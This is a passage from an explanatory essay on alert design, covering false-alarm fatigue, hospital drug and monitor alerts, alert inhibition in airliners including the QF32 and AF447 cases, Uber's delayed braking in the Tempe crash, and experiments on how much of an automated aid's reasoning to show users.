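The cry-wolf effect occurs when people stop responding to true alerts because they have had too many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, with 138 students working on a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The others responded to all the alarms or none.

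Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is inefficient if people cannot tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. For a serious hazard, it can make sense to respond to every alarm even if most are false.

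A worker at the jar factory who behaved like these students would catch about 9 faulty jars with the lenient setting and about 46 with the strict one. This is only an extrapolation, since factory workers may be more careful with baby food than students are in an experiment. But it shows how a detector that misses more hazards could still prevent more harm.

People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), also in a simulated chemical plant, in which people with no way of checking ignored many alarms when few were true. They ignored far fewer when they could look up whether an alarm was valid, even if this took more effort. But people started ignoring alarms again when the experimenters made the other task more demanding, so the greenhouse thermometer would help less on a busy day.

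Designers sometimes want a minimum standard for reliability. Schuler reports that Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with a diagnostic aid than without it when the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so other features of the task mattered too.

The 70% figure is easy to misuse because it covers all of an aid's judgements, including when it gives no alert. At the lenient setting, the jar sensor is right about 99% of the time by this measure, although 91% of its alerts are false. A broken sensor that never gave an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. For rare hazards, a designer should instead separately measure the share of alerts that are true and the share of hazards that the system misses.

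Evidence from air traffic control suggests that experienced users can tolerate many false alarms. Control centres have software that alerts controllers when two aircraft may come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. At facilities with higher false alarm rates, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft came too close no more often than at the other facilities.

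Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, which probably explains much of this result. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so the alert was a backup and they could judge for themselves whether it was true. The jar worker cannot see a tiny leak and is much less able to check an alert.

About half the alerts in the study were true, so the study also cannot show how controllers would respond to a system with a higher share of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes such a system in West Africa, which produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts classified 313 of them as false. A true alert can also be a nuisance, for example if the controller has already dealt with the problem. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that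 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances.

### How doctors respond to drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have much more experience with excessive alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn of a possible interaction with another drug, too high a dose or a patient's allergy. Hospitals call it an override when the doctor dismisses the alert and keeps the order.

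Users often override medication alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts that one record system showed them in 2023. Pharmacists saw more of these alerts than any other group.

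These rates alone do not prove that doctors are careless or tired of alerts, because if only 5% of alerts are relevant, a perfect doctor would override 95% of them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers read the records behind 382 medication alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so the relevant share among all alerts was probably higher.

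To find out whether overrides are harmful, researchers have to judge each one. O'Sullivan and her co-authors found that the share of inappropriate overrides was 3.2% in some studies and over 90% in others. An average would mean little because hospitals use different software and define "inappropriate" differently.

Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at risk. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) describes a study by Wong and colleagues that counted potential and definite adverse drug events (injuries caused by medication). The study found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For drug-interaction alerts, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0. Hindsight may explain some of the gap if the reviewers knew what had happened to the patients, but the gap is large enough to suggest that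 doctors were dismissing some important alerts along with the useless ones.

It is less clear that the alerts help patients overall. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues compared two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three that introduced electronic records without them. The alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm. Of 37,229 potential interactions, only 200 harmed a patient. If software gave an alert for every potential interaction, more than 99% of its alerts would therefore be for interactions that caused no harm, even if each alert correctly stated that the two drugs could interact.

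*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors changed their prescribing, although the true effect could have been close to zero. The odds of a harmful interaction fell by 14%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Deaths were too rare to compare reliably, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without.

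*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a broader review, is more favourable. It covers 69 studies of many types of prescribing alert, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Interaction alerts did worse than most, with benefits in only 5 of 10 studies, compared with 9 of 11 for alerts based on laboratory results and 4 of 4 for allergy alerts. Laboratory alerts use data about the particular patient, which may explain why doctors found them more useful.

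50 of the 56 studies that were not randomised reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials. This suggests that weaker methods exaggerated the benefits. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients.

### Whether showing fewer drug alerts works better

The most informative trial, reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024), included 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units introduced software that gave alerts only for drug combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients. They adopted it at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had it with those still waiting.

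The number of high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 after the change. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers attributed a 12% reduction to the new alerts (95% confidence interval 5–18%). Cutting low-value alerts can therefore accompany safer prescribing. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the software added alerts, so the overall figure combines the effects of narrowing an existing alert system and introducing a selective one.

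Alerts based on a patient's own test results also get more attention. Some people have genetic variants that slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts about these variants (63%). That is about three times the usual rate for interaction alerts, but the two kinds of alert differ too much for a fair comparison.

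Doctors accepted only 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, compared with 96% (912 of 949) for other patients. They may have overridden the alerts for the first group because they reasoned that a drug the patient had already taken without trouble was safe to prescribe again.

Before switching off the alert for all patients who had taken these painkillers, which would eliminate 845 of the 882 overrides, the designer would need to find out how often those patients came to harm. A previous prescription does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug, and a dose that was harmless for a week may cause harm if taken for a year. A better alert might mention the previous prescription and explain why the risk remains.

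### Removing a false alert and hiding a true one

Designers can reduce alerts by removing false ones or hiding true ones. A count of alerts doesn't distinguish between the two, but users lose nothing when a false alert is removed, while hiding a true one may keep them from learning of a real condition. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, judge separately whether an alert's content is correct and whether it is relevant to the patient. An alert with incorrect content needs to be fixed, but a correct alert that is irrelevant to one patient may only need to be less prominent, since it could be relevant to the next.

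Many false alerts occur because the system doesn't use available information. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) concerns patients whose records list an allergy but also say they tolerate the drug. Other false alerts come from mistakes in the trigger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) mentions an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Restricting that alert to the admitting staff reduces false alerts without reducing detection, whereas raising a threshold reduces both.

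Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or oxygen level leaves the permitted range. Hospitals can reduce these alarms by changing thresholds and delays. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports an average of 42 to 155 alarms a day for each monitored patient on children's wards, of which only 0.5–1% warrant action. According to Lehet, Lopez and colleagues, research by Bonafide and others found that nurses responded more slowly to true alarms if the patient had already had many nuisance alarms. This slower response is more worrying than a high override rate because it concerns alarms that needed a response.

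McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022) used over 150,000 hours of recordings from general wards to estimate how many alarms different settings would produce. Lowering the oxygen threshold from 88% to 80% cut alarms by 88%. Adding a 15-second delay cut the remainder by 71%, leaving about 3.5% of the original alarms. Many of the eliminated alarms would have been false, for example because the sensor had slipped. But an oxygen level of 84% that lasts for several minutes is real, and it would not set off an alarm at the new threshold. The estimates do not show whether patients would be as safe with the new settings.

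Kalden, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *The Physiological Effects of an Adjusted Alarm Architecture*, did examine patients, on an eight-bed neonatal intensive care unit in Rotterdam. They gave nurses handheld devices that received only some of the monitors' alarms. Most of the urgent red alarms still came through at once. The system delayed yellow low-oxygen warnings by almost three minutes so that brief dips could resolve without interrupting anyone. It never forwarded some alarms, including red ones for a stopped heart, because staff said these were always false on that unit.

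The monitors produced about 3,800 alarms a day, and the devices passed on 615, a reduction of 84%. Yellow alarms fell by 95% and red ones by 5%. The researchers compared 47 infants with 54 who had been on the unit the previous autumn. They found no significant difference in the number of dangerous drops in oxygen or heart rate, or in how long and deep the milder drops were.

These results are encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. The original alarms still sounded at the central station, and nurses in the open ward could hear them, so the system had not really hidden anything. With only 47 infants, the study could also easily have missed a rare harm. If the change had injured one infant in 50, the chance of seeing no injuries would have been 39%.

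Of the 12 nurses who answered a survey, 11 felt they were missing important alarms on the device. Some thought it still passed on too many. A nurse with both hands in an incubator also could not easily see why the device was sounding for another infant. Designers may need to send users fewer alarms and give them more context, such as a short message they can read at a glance.

Red alarms for a stopped heart need special caution. Experience can suggest, but not prove, that an alarm is always false. The devices withheld 1,919 red alarms in three months. Even if staff had checked them all and found every one false, up to about 1 in 640 such alarms could still be real, at 95% confidence. Before removing such an alarm, a designer should confirm that another one would reveal the same emergency. Delays need the same check, because some emergencies require an immediate response. One of Uber's self-driving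 test cars, for example, held back emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Evidence from other intensive care units does not establish whether wards with fewer alarms are safer. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) covers nine studies. The changes they tested generally reduced alarms and fatigue, but the researchers rarely measured patient outcomes. A hospital that reduces its alarms should therefore keep recording the ones it hides and compare them with patient outcomes.

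### Graded alerts

A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how likely the hazard is rather than just reporting that it is present. This can let the designer use two thresholds instead of choosing between them. The jar sensor, for example, could sound a chime for jars above the strict threshold and show a silent amber light for those that pass only the lenient one.

The calculation also shows that the weaker alerts find few faulty jars. The chime would sound for 95 faulty jars and 100 good ones, so about half of its alerts would be true. The amber light would come on for the remaining 903 jars that the lenient setting flags, only four of which are faulty. If both groups set off the same alarm, workers could not tell them apart, and those who had learned to ignore the alarm would miss the jars most likely to be faulty. If the four faulty jars in the amber group are worth finding,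 the company could divert that group to a separate belt and inspect it when the line is quiet.

Laboratory evidence for graded alerts is modest. Schuler describes an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues (1988) that compared ordinary alarms with alarms showing four levels of likelihood. The graded alarms helped only when the main task was difficult. The experiment had only six participants, although each completed thousands of trials. In a later study by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), a graded alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects.

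Telling people in advance how often an alert is true may also help. Wang and colleagues (2009) found that people using an imperfect aid to distinguish friends from enemies relied on it more appropriately if they knew its predictive value. Schuler found that people who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than others, but his participants got feedback on every trial, so they could soon work out the aid's reliability. A nurse or a pilot may wait years to see enough true alerts to do this, and would probably benefit more from being given the figure.

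The wording of the label makes a considerable difference. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The doctors were right in 10% of cases when they were given probabilities, and in 46% when they were given counts of people. A label such as "Of every 100 jars with this alert, 49 have a faulty seal" is therefore better than one stating the sensor's detection and false alarm rates. The company would need to update the label if the share of faulty seals changed. If a new machine halved it, only about 32 of every 100 alerts would be true, even though the sensor worked as before.

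Hospitals more often grade alerts by how serious the problem is. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital put different kinds of problem at different levels, so we cannot tell from the figures how much the level itself influenced doctors. But staff disregarded over 51,000 reminders, which raises doubts about them. Users of coding agents may click through constant requests for approval in much the same way. The hospital could move most reminders to a page that doctors can open when they want, or send them to a pharmacist. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* discusses grading alerts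 by risk and sending some to pharmacists.

Making more alerts mandatory would raise the response rate but could harm patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The combination can be dangerous, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others had their warfarin stopped by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early. Users may ignore alerts they can dismiss, but they need to be able to dismiss an alert when it is wrong.

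## Delaying or suppressing messages at critical moments

Even a true and important alert can do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. An airliner's crew needs to know about an electrical fault, but if a chime makes them brake hard as they accelerate through 140 knots, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. In the net-benefit formula, L, the harm from a wrong override, is very large for those few seconds and almost zero a few minutes later. Alert inhibition lets a designer hold the message until L has fallen.

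### How airliners hold back alerts

Airliners follow a design principle that pilots call the quiet, dark cockpit. When every system is working normally, almost no lights are on and no alert is sounding, so anything that lights up or makes a noise deserves attention. A lamp can also be dark because its bulb has failed, so crews test the lamps.

Before each takeoff, the crew works out a decision speed called V1. If they start braking by V1, they can stop on the runway. After that they normally have to take off, even if an engine fails. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so at a steady deceleration of 3 m/s² an aircraft would need about 280 metres to stop from 80 knots and about 860 metres from 140. A high-speed stop can also burst the tyres or set the brakes on fire, so it makes sense only if flying would be more dangerous.

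During takeoff, the Airbus A320 holds back most of its less serious alerts from 80 knots until it reaches 1,500 feet or two minutes after liftoff, whichever comes first. On landing, it does the same from 800 feet until it has slowed to 80 knots. While alerts are on hold, the crew sees a memo on the screen, "T.O. INHIBIT" or "LDG INHIBIT". When the hold ends, the screen shows any alert whose cause is still present.

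During takeoff, Boeing's 777 suppresses the caution light and beeper from 80 knots until about 400 feet. After V1 it also delays the bell for an engine fire, because the crew can no longer stop safely and must first get the aircraft climbing. Airbus lets its engine fire warning sound throughout the takeoff but trains crews to wait until about 400 feet before acting on it, which leads to much the same response.

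Automatic landings have a similar threshold, called the alert height. If certain parts of the landing system fail above this height, the crew abandons the approach, but below it the aircraft can finish the landing without them. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, allows designers to suppress alerts about some of these failures below the alert height, if this suits the operation.

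### What the US rules require

The current US rule on cockpit alerts, which took effect in January 2011, ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and act (FAA, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, 2022). It replaced a 1977 rule that prescribed separate coloured lights and that the FAA had never amended.

| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
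| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a light and a chime. The system must remove an alert once its cause is gone, and designers must prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary".

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), Advisory Circular 25.1322-1, is non-binding guidance on how manufacturers can comply. It advises inhibiting an alert if the crew could create a hazard by responding to it or being distracted by it, or if they don't need the information. Designers can also inhibit several alerts that follow from one failure and replace them with a single alert. Manufacturers should show by analysis and testing that delaying or inhibiting an alert does not harm safety.

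Inhibition stops an alert from appearing, but crews also need to silence alerts that have already appeared. Under the rule, they must be able to acknowledge each warning or caution and stop its chime or flashing light, unless another requirement makes it continuous. They usually do this by pressing a lit switch. The circular says that if they clear a message while the fault remains, they should be able to recall it and to tell that some messages are out of view.

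A broken alerting system may keep producing the same false alert. If the noise interferes with flying, the crew must be able to shut it off. Designers must place this control where pilots won't use it by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must give a "clear and unmistakable" sign that the alert is off. The FAA circular also rules out pulling circuit breakers as the primary way to suppress a false alert. The crew of AirAsia flight 8501 apparently pulled circuit breakers in response to a genuine alert.

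Crews should not be able to cancel some warning sounds. The US Department of Transportation (2013) repeats the circular's advice that the tone for an urgent danger such as a stall should continue until the danger has passed, unless the tone prevents the crew from dealing with the danger.

### Too many messages at once: Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Debris damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems, but the crew returned and landed safely, according to *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator.

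David Evans, a senior captain on board, later recalled 43 messages in the first minute and about ten more after that. Their subjects included the fuel system, the centre of gravity and the loss of automatic thrust and landing. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* reports that the crew considered returning immediately but decided to circle east of Singapore while they worked through the messages and the procedure for each one. This took 50 minutes, or roughly a minute per message. They then checked how well they could control the aircraft before approaching the runway.

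This crew had the unusual advantages of five pilots in the cockpit, two of them captains who check other pilots' work, and an autopilot that was still flying the aircraft. Two pilots struggling to control the aircraft by hand could not have spent 50 minutes reading messages.

Combining related alerts, as the FAA circular suggests, works when designers know which failures follow from which. If a generator fails and ten pumps stop, one message about the generator can replace ten about the pumps. But fragments of a burst engine cut whatever wires and pipes are in their way, and no designer could list every combination of failures that might result. If the software held back messages because they appeared to share a cause, it could hide a separate fault. It is safer to show the most urgent messages first and let the crew open the rest when they are ready.

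### A warning that stopped during a stall: Air France flight 447

Seventeen months earlier, another Airbus crew had faced a burst of alerts with much less time to understand them. Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigator BEA, describes what happened.

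The A330 measures its airspeed with tubes called Pitot probes. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which does not prevent a stall. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in charge. The co-pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The ice had affected each speed display for about a minute at most.

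Several computers had detected the problem with the speed measurements, but the screen listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. A loud chord, which signalled that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the main stall warning. The button that would have stopped the chord was unlit, and one of the crew pressed the lit button next to it, which cancelled a different alert.

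The stall warning is a synthetic voice calling "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket. It depends on vanes that measure the angle of attack, which need enough airflow to be reliable. To avoid false warnings, the designers made the computers reject the vanes' readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots. This makes sense on the ground, but in a deep stall, air meets the Pitot probes at such a steep angle that they can register very little speed even while the aircraft is falling fast.

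The main stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. By the end, the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The measured speeds then became invalid and the warning stopped, just after the captain had returned to the cockpit. About half a minute later, the co-pilot pushed the nose down, which is how to recover from a stall, but the speeds became valid again and the warning came back.

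The BEA wrote that the pilot flying appeared to have responded to the warning at least twice by raising the nose, which silenced it. It also thought the warning's stops and starts had made the situation harder for the captain to understand, but it did not conclude that they caused the crash. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and by the time the captain returned it was "doubtless already too late" to regain control.

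The 60-knot rule does not appear in the BEA's final list of possible reasons the crew disregarded the warning. The list includes too little training, the lack of a visual indication and possible confusion with flying too fast. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the warning, so the investigators could not establish whether they had disbelieved it or never noticed it.

The 60-knot rule may still have helped make the crew distrust the stall warning before they most needed it. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded twice, very briefly. BEA found that it should have lasted several seconds but was cut short because some measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. The final list of reasons includes these brief early warnings, which the crew could have taken for false alarms.

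The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, also misled the crew. It disappeared when the speed readings were lost and reappeared by itself several times. Four seconds before the main stall warning, the bars returned in a different mode and directed the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Pilots could easily take their return as a sign that the bars were reliable. The autopilot, by contrast, stayed off until someone switched it on again. BEA recommended reviewing whether crews should also have to switch the flight director back on themselves, and how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

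### Uber's one-second delay in Tempe

Uber's self-driving test cars delayed an action as well as a message. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them, a modified Volvo, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver, who was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The driver's phone was streaming a television show.

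Uber had capped the car's automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began, even though she was the main safeguard during it.

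| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
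| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The one-second delay began, with no alert |
| 0.2 | Still in the car's path | An alert sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The driver took the steering wheel |

The car did not brake hard after the delay either, because Uber had designed it to use its full permitted braking only if this would avoid a crash, not to make one less severe.

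A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited the car's braking. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, the braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard, after 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph.

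An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late as well, since people often need a second or more to react to something unexpected. The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system might have given an earlier alert, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands.

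In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are encouraging, but Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

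The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that Uber had done too little to prevent complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. After the crash, it restored the second person, kept Volvo's system available and let its own software brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

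The most serious mistake came before the delay. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movements. It also treated unidentified objects as stationary, so when it could not tell where she was going, it acted as if she were standing still. A message at every reclassification might have bothered the driver constantly, but the car could have slowed down until it had tracked her consistently.

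### Conditions for a sound inhibition

Many freezers warm slightly when they defrost, so a designer might suppress the high-temperature alarm during defrosting. The designer then has to make sure that this doesn't hide a real failure.

The hold must end while the user still has time to act. Let T be the time between the system detecting a hazard and the hazard doing harm, r the time the user needs to respond, and m the time the response takes to work. The longest safe hold is

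**h = T − r − m**

If food starts to spoil four hours after the freezer fails, and the owner needs an hour to get home and half an hour to move the food, the alarm can wait for up to two and a half hours. A 20-minute hold for defrosting is well within that limit. In the Tempe crash, only 1.2 seconds were available and the driver needed most of that to react, so even a one-second hold was too long. Designers should base the limit on the shortest plausible time before harm, because a limit based on the average would be too long when the user has the least time.

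A time limit is especially useful when a person starts the hold, because people forget to end it. Pilots who deliberately fly low sometimes silence their terrain warnings because the alerts can become a nuisance. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that this can lead to crashes into the ground, especially when the weather worsens. The FAA recommended that operators review their training, but a switch that turned the warnings back on after a few minutes would depend less on pilots' memories.

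The designer also has to specify how held alerts return. If the freezer is still too warm when defrosting ends, the alarm should sound at once; otherwise, a log entry is enough, and a repairer may later find it useful. If several alerts return together, the most urgent should appear first. If a display can come back in a different mode, as the flight director did on flight 447, the user should have to confirm the new mode before relying on it.

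An alert should not stop when its data become invalid. If the freezer's temperature probe comes loose while the alarm is sounding, the alarm should continue until a valid reading shows that the food is cold. On the A330, designers could have applied the 60-knot rule only when wheel sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground. But a broken vane could then set off a continuous false warning in flight, like the stick shaker on Lion Air flight 610. The crew would need an off switch of the kind the FAA rule requires, which is protected against accidental use and clearly shows when the warning is off.

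The FAA circular tells manufacturers to look for any single failure that could disable both a system and its alert. On Flight 447, the stall produced the low speed readings that silenced the stall warning, which suggests that manufacturers should also check whether a hazard can disable its own alert.

Users also need to be able to distinguish "no problem" from "cannot tell". The freezer could do this with four displays:

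| State | Display | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cold enough | "−18°C" | None |
| Warm, with the alarm on hold | "Defrosting until 14:20" | None |
| Too warm | "−6°C", in red | Continuous alarm |
| Probe not working | "Temperature unknown" | One short beep |

If the freezer had only an alarm, it would be silent in the first two states and the fourth, and the owner might assume the silence meant the same thing each time. The A330 distinguished these cases for airspeed by showing a flag when the reading was invalid. But when the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, the crew heard the same silence they would have heard if they had recovered from the stall.

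Not every missing reading needs a message. According to the FAA circular, the failure of one sensor among several may not require an alert, but the failure of a system's only sensor should. In a freezer with two probes, the designer could log the first failure for the repairer without telling the owner. If the second probe also fails, the owner needs to know, because the freezer can no longer detect whether the food is safe. An FAA paper records a disagreement between the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities over the flags that show such failures on pilots' main displays.

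## Choosing how much internal detail to show

A designer who has decided to show a message still has to decide how much detail to include. When both of a freezer's temperature probes fail, the message "Temperature unknown" gives the owner enough to act on. The display could also show each probe's last reading, the likely cause of the fault and the chance that the food has thawed. Extra detail might help users recognise a mistake, but it also gives them more to read and might tempt them to second-guess automation that is working.

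In simulator and laboratory studies, showing people an automated aid's reasoning has usually led them to follow it more readily when it is right. The same information seldom makes them better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Three levels of detail

Many of these experiments use a model of transparency that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. They based it on situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A navigation app can illustrate the model's three levels:

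| Level | What the user sees | Navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the automation is doing or proposing, and its goal | "Turn left onto Mill Lane" |
| 2 | Its reasons | "Accident ahead on the main road" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how certain this is | "Arriving about 8:40, or 8:55 if Mill Lane is busy" |

Researchers normally add the levels in order, so a Level 3 display includes the first two. If people do better with all three levels than with the first alone, the improvement could come from the reasons (Level 2), the forecast (Level 3) or both.

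The levels are a useful checklist, but adding a level may not improve a display. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed attempts to validate the model. They found that researchers had put similar information at different levels, even within the laboratory that proposed the model. Performance and trust sometimes improved as researchers added levels, but effects on workload and awareness were mostly weak or absent.

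Even the least transparent displays in the main experiments below show people what the automation recommends or which tasks it can take over. The experiments therefore test the effect of withholding reasons and forecasts. They don't support hiding a failure, or hiding the existence of a function, as Boeing did with MCAS.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

The most detailed evidence comes from a task in which people choose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles, which could be aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel consumption and visibility to others, allowing for conditions such as rain along the route. A computer aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the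 other. The aid was right 75% of the time.

Each student completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one. The low-transparency display showed the weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and visibility. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each of these, with bar graphs of its calculations. If the aid had left some rain out of its calculations, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

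With the more detailed display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more. But they were no more likely to reject wrong advice, even though the display showed the evidence they needed.

The researchers reported that students had become better at telling right advice from wrong and also more biased towards agreeing. These findings are compatible. Let h be the share of right advice that people accept, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. Their ability to tell the two apart is d′, the measure used earlier for the jar sensor, which here equals z(h) − z(w). Their bias is

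**c = −½[z(h) + z(w)]**

where a negative value means that people lean towards agreeing. Suppose that h rises from 88% to 92% while w stays at 30%. Then d′ rises from 1.70 to 1.93, and c moves from −0.33 to −0.44. A designer who looked only at d′ might conclude that users had become better at catching errors, although they would still be accepting 30% of the wrong advice.

The same research group found a similar pattern in a later study, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), which tested 73 students with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Students accepted 88% of correct advice with the less detailed display and 92% with the more detailed one. The researchers then pooled this experiment with five others that used the same or a very similar task. On average, more detail increased trust and acceptance of correct advice, and reduced decision time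 and workload. It did not increase rejection of wrong advice.

In the net-benefit formula, rejecting correct advice counts as an unnecessary override. The extra detail reduced the rate of these overrides from 12% to 8%, so b₁ − b₀ was −0.04. The rate of correct overrides hardly changed, so a₁ − a₀ was close to zero. Hiding reasons to prevent harmful overrides may therefore increase them.

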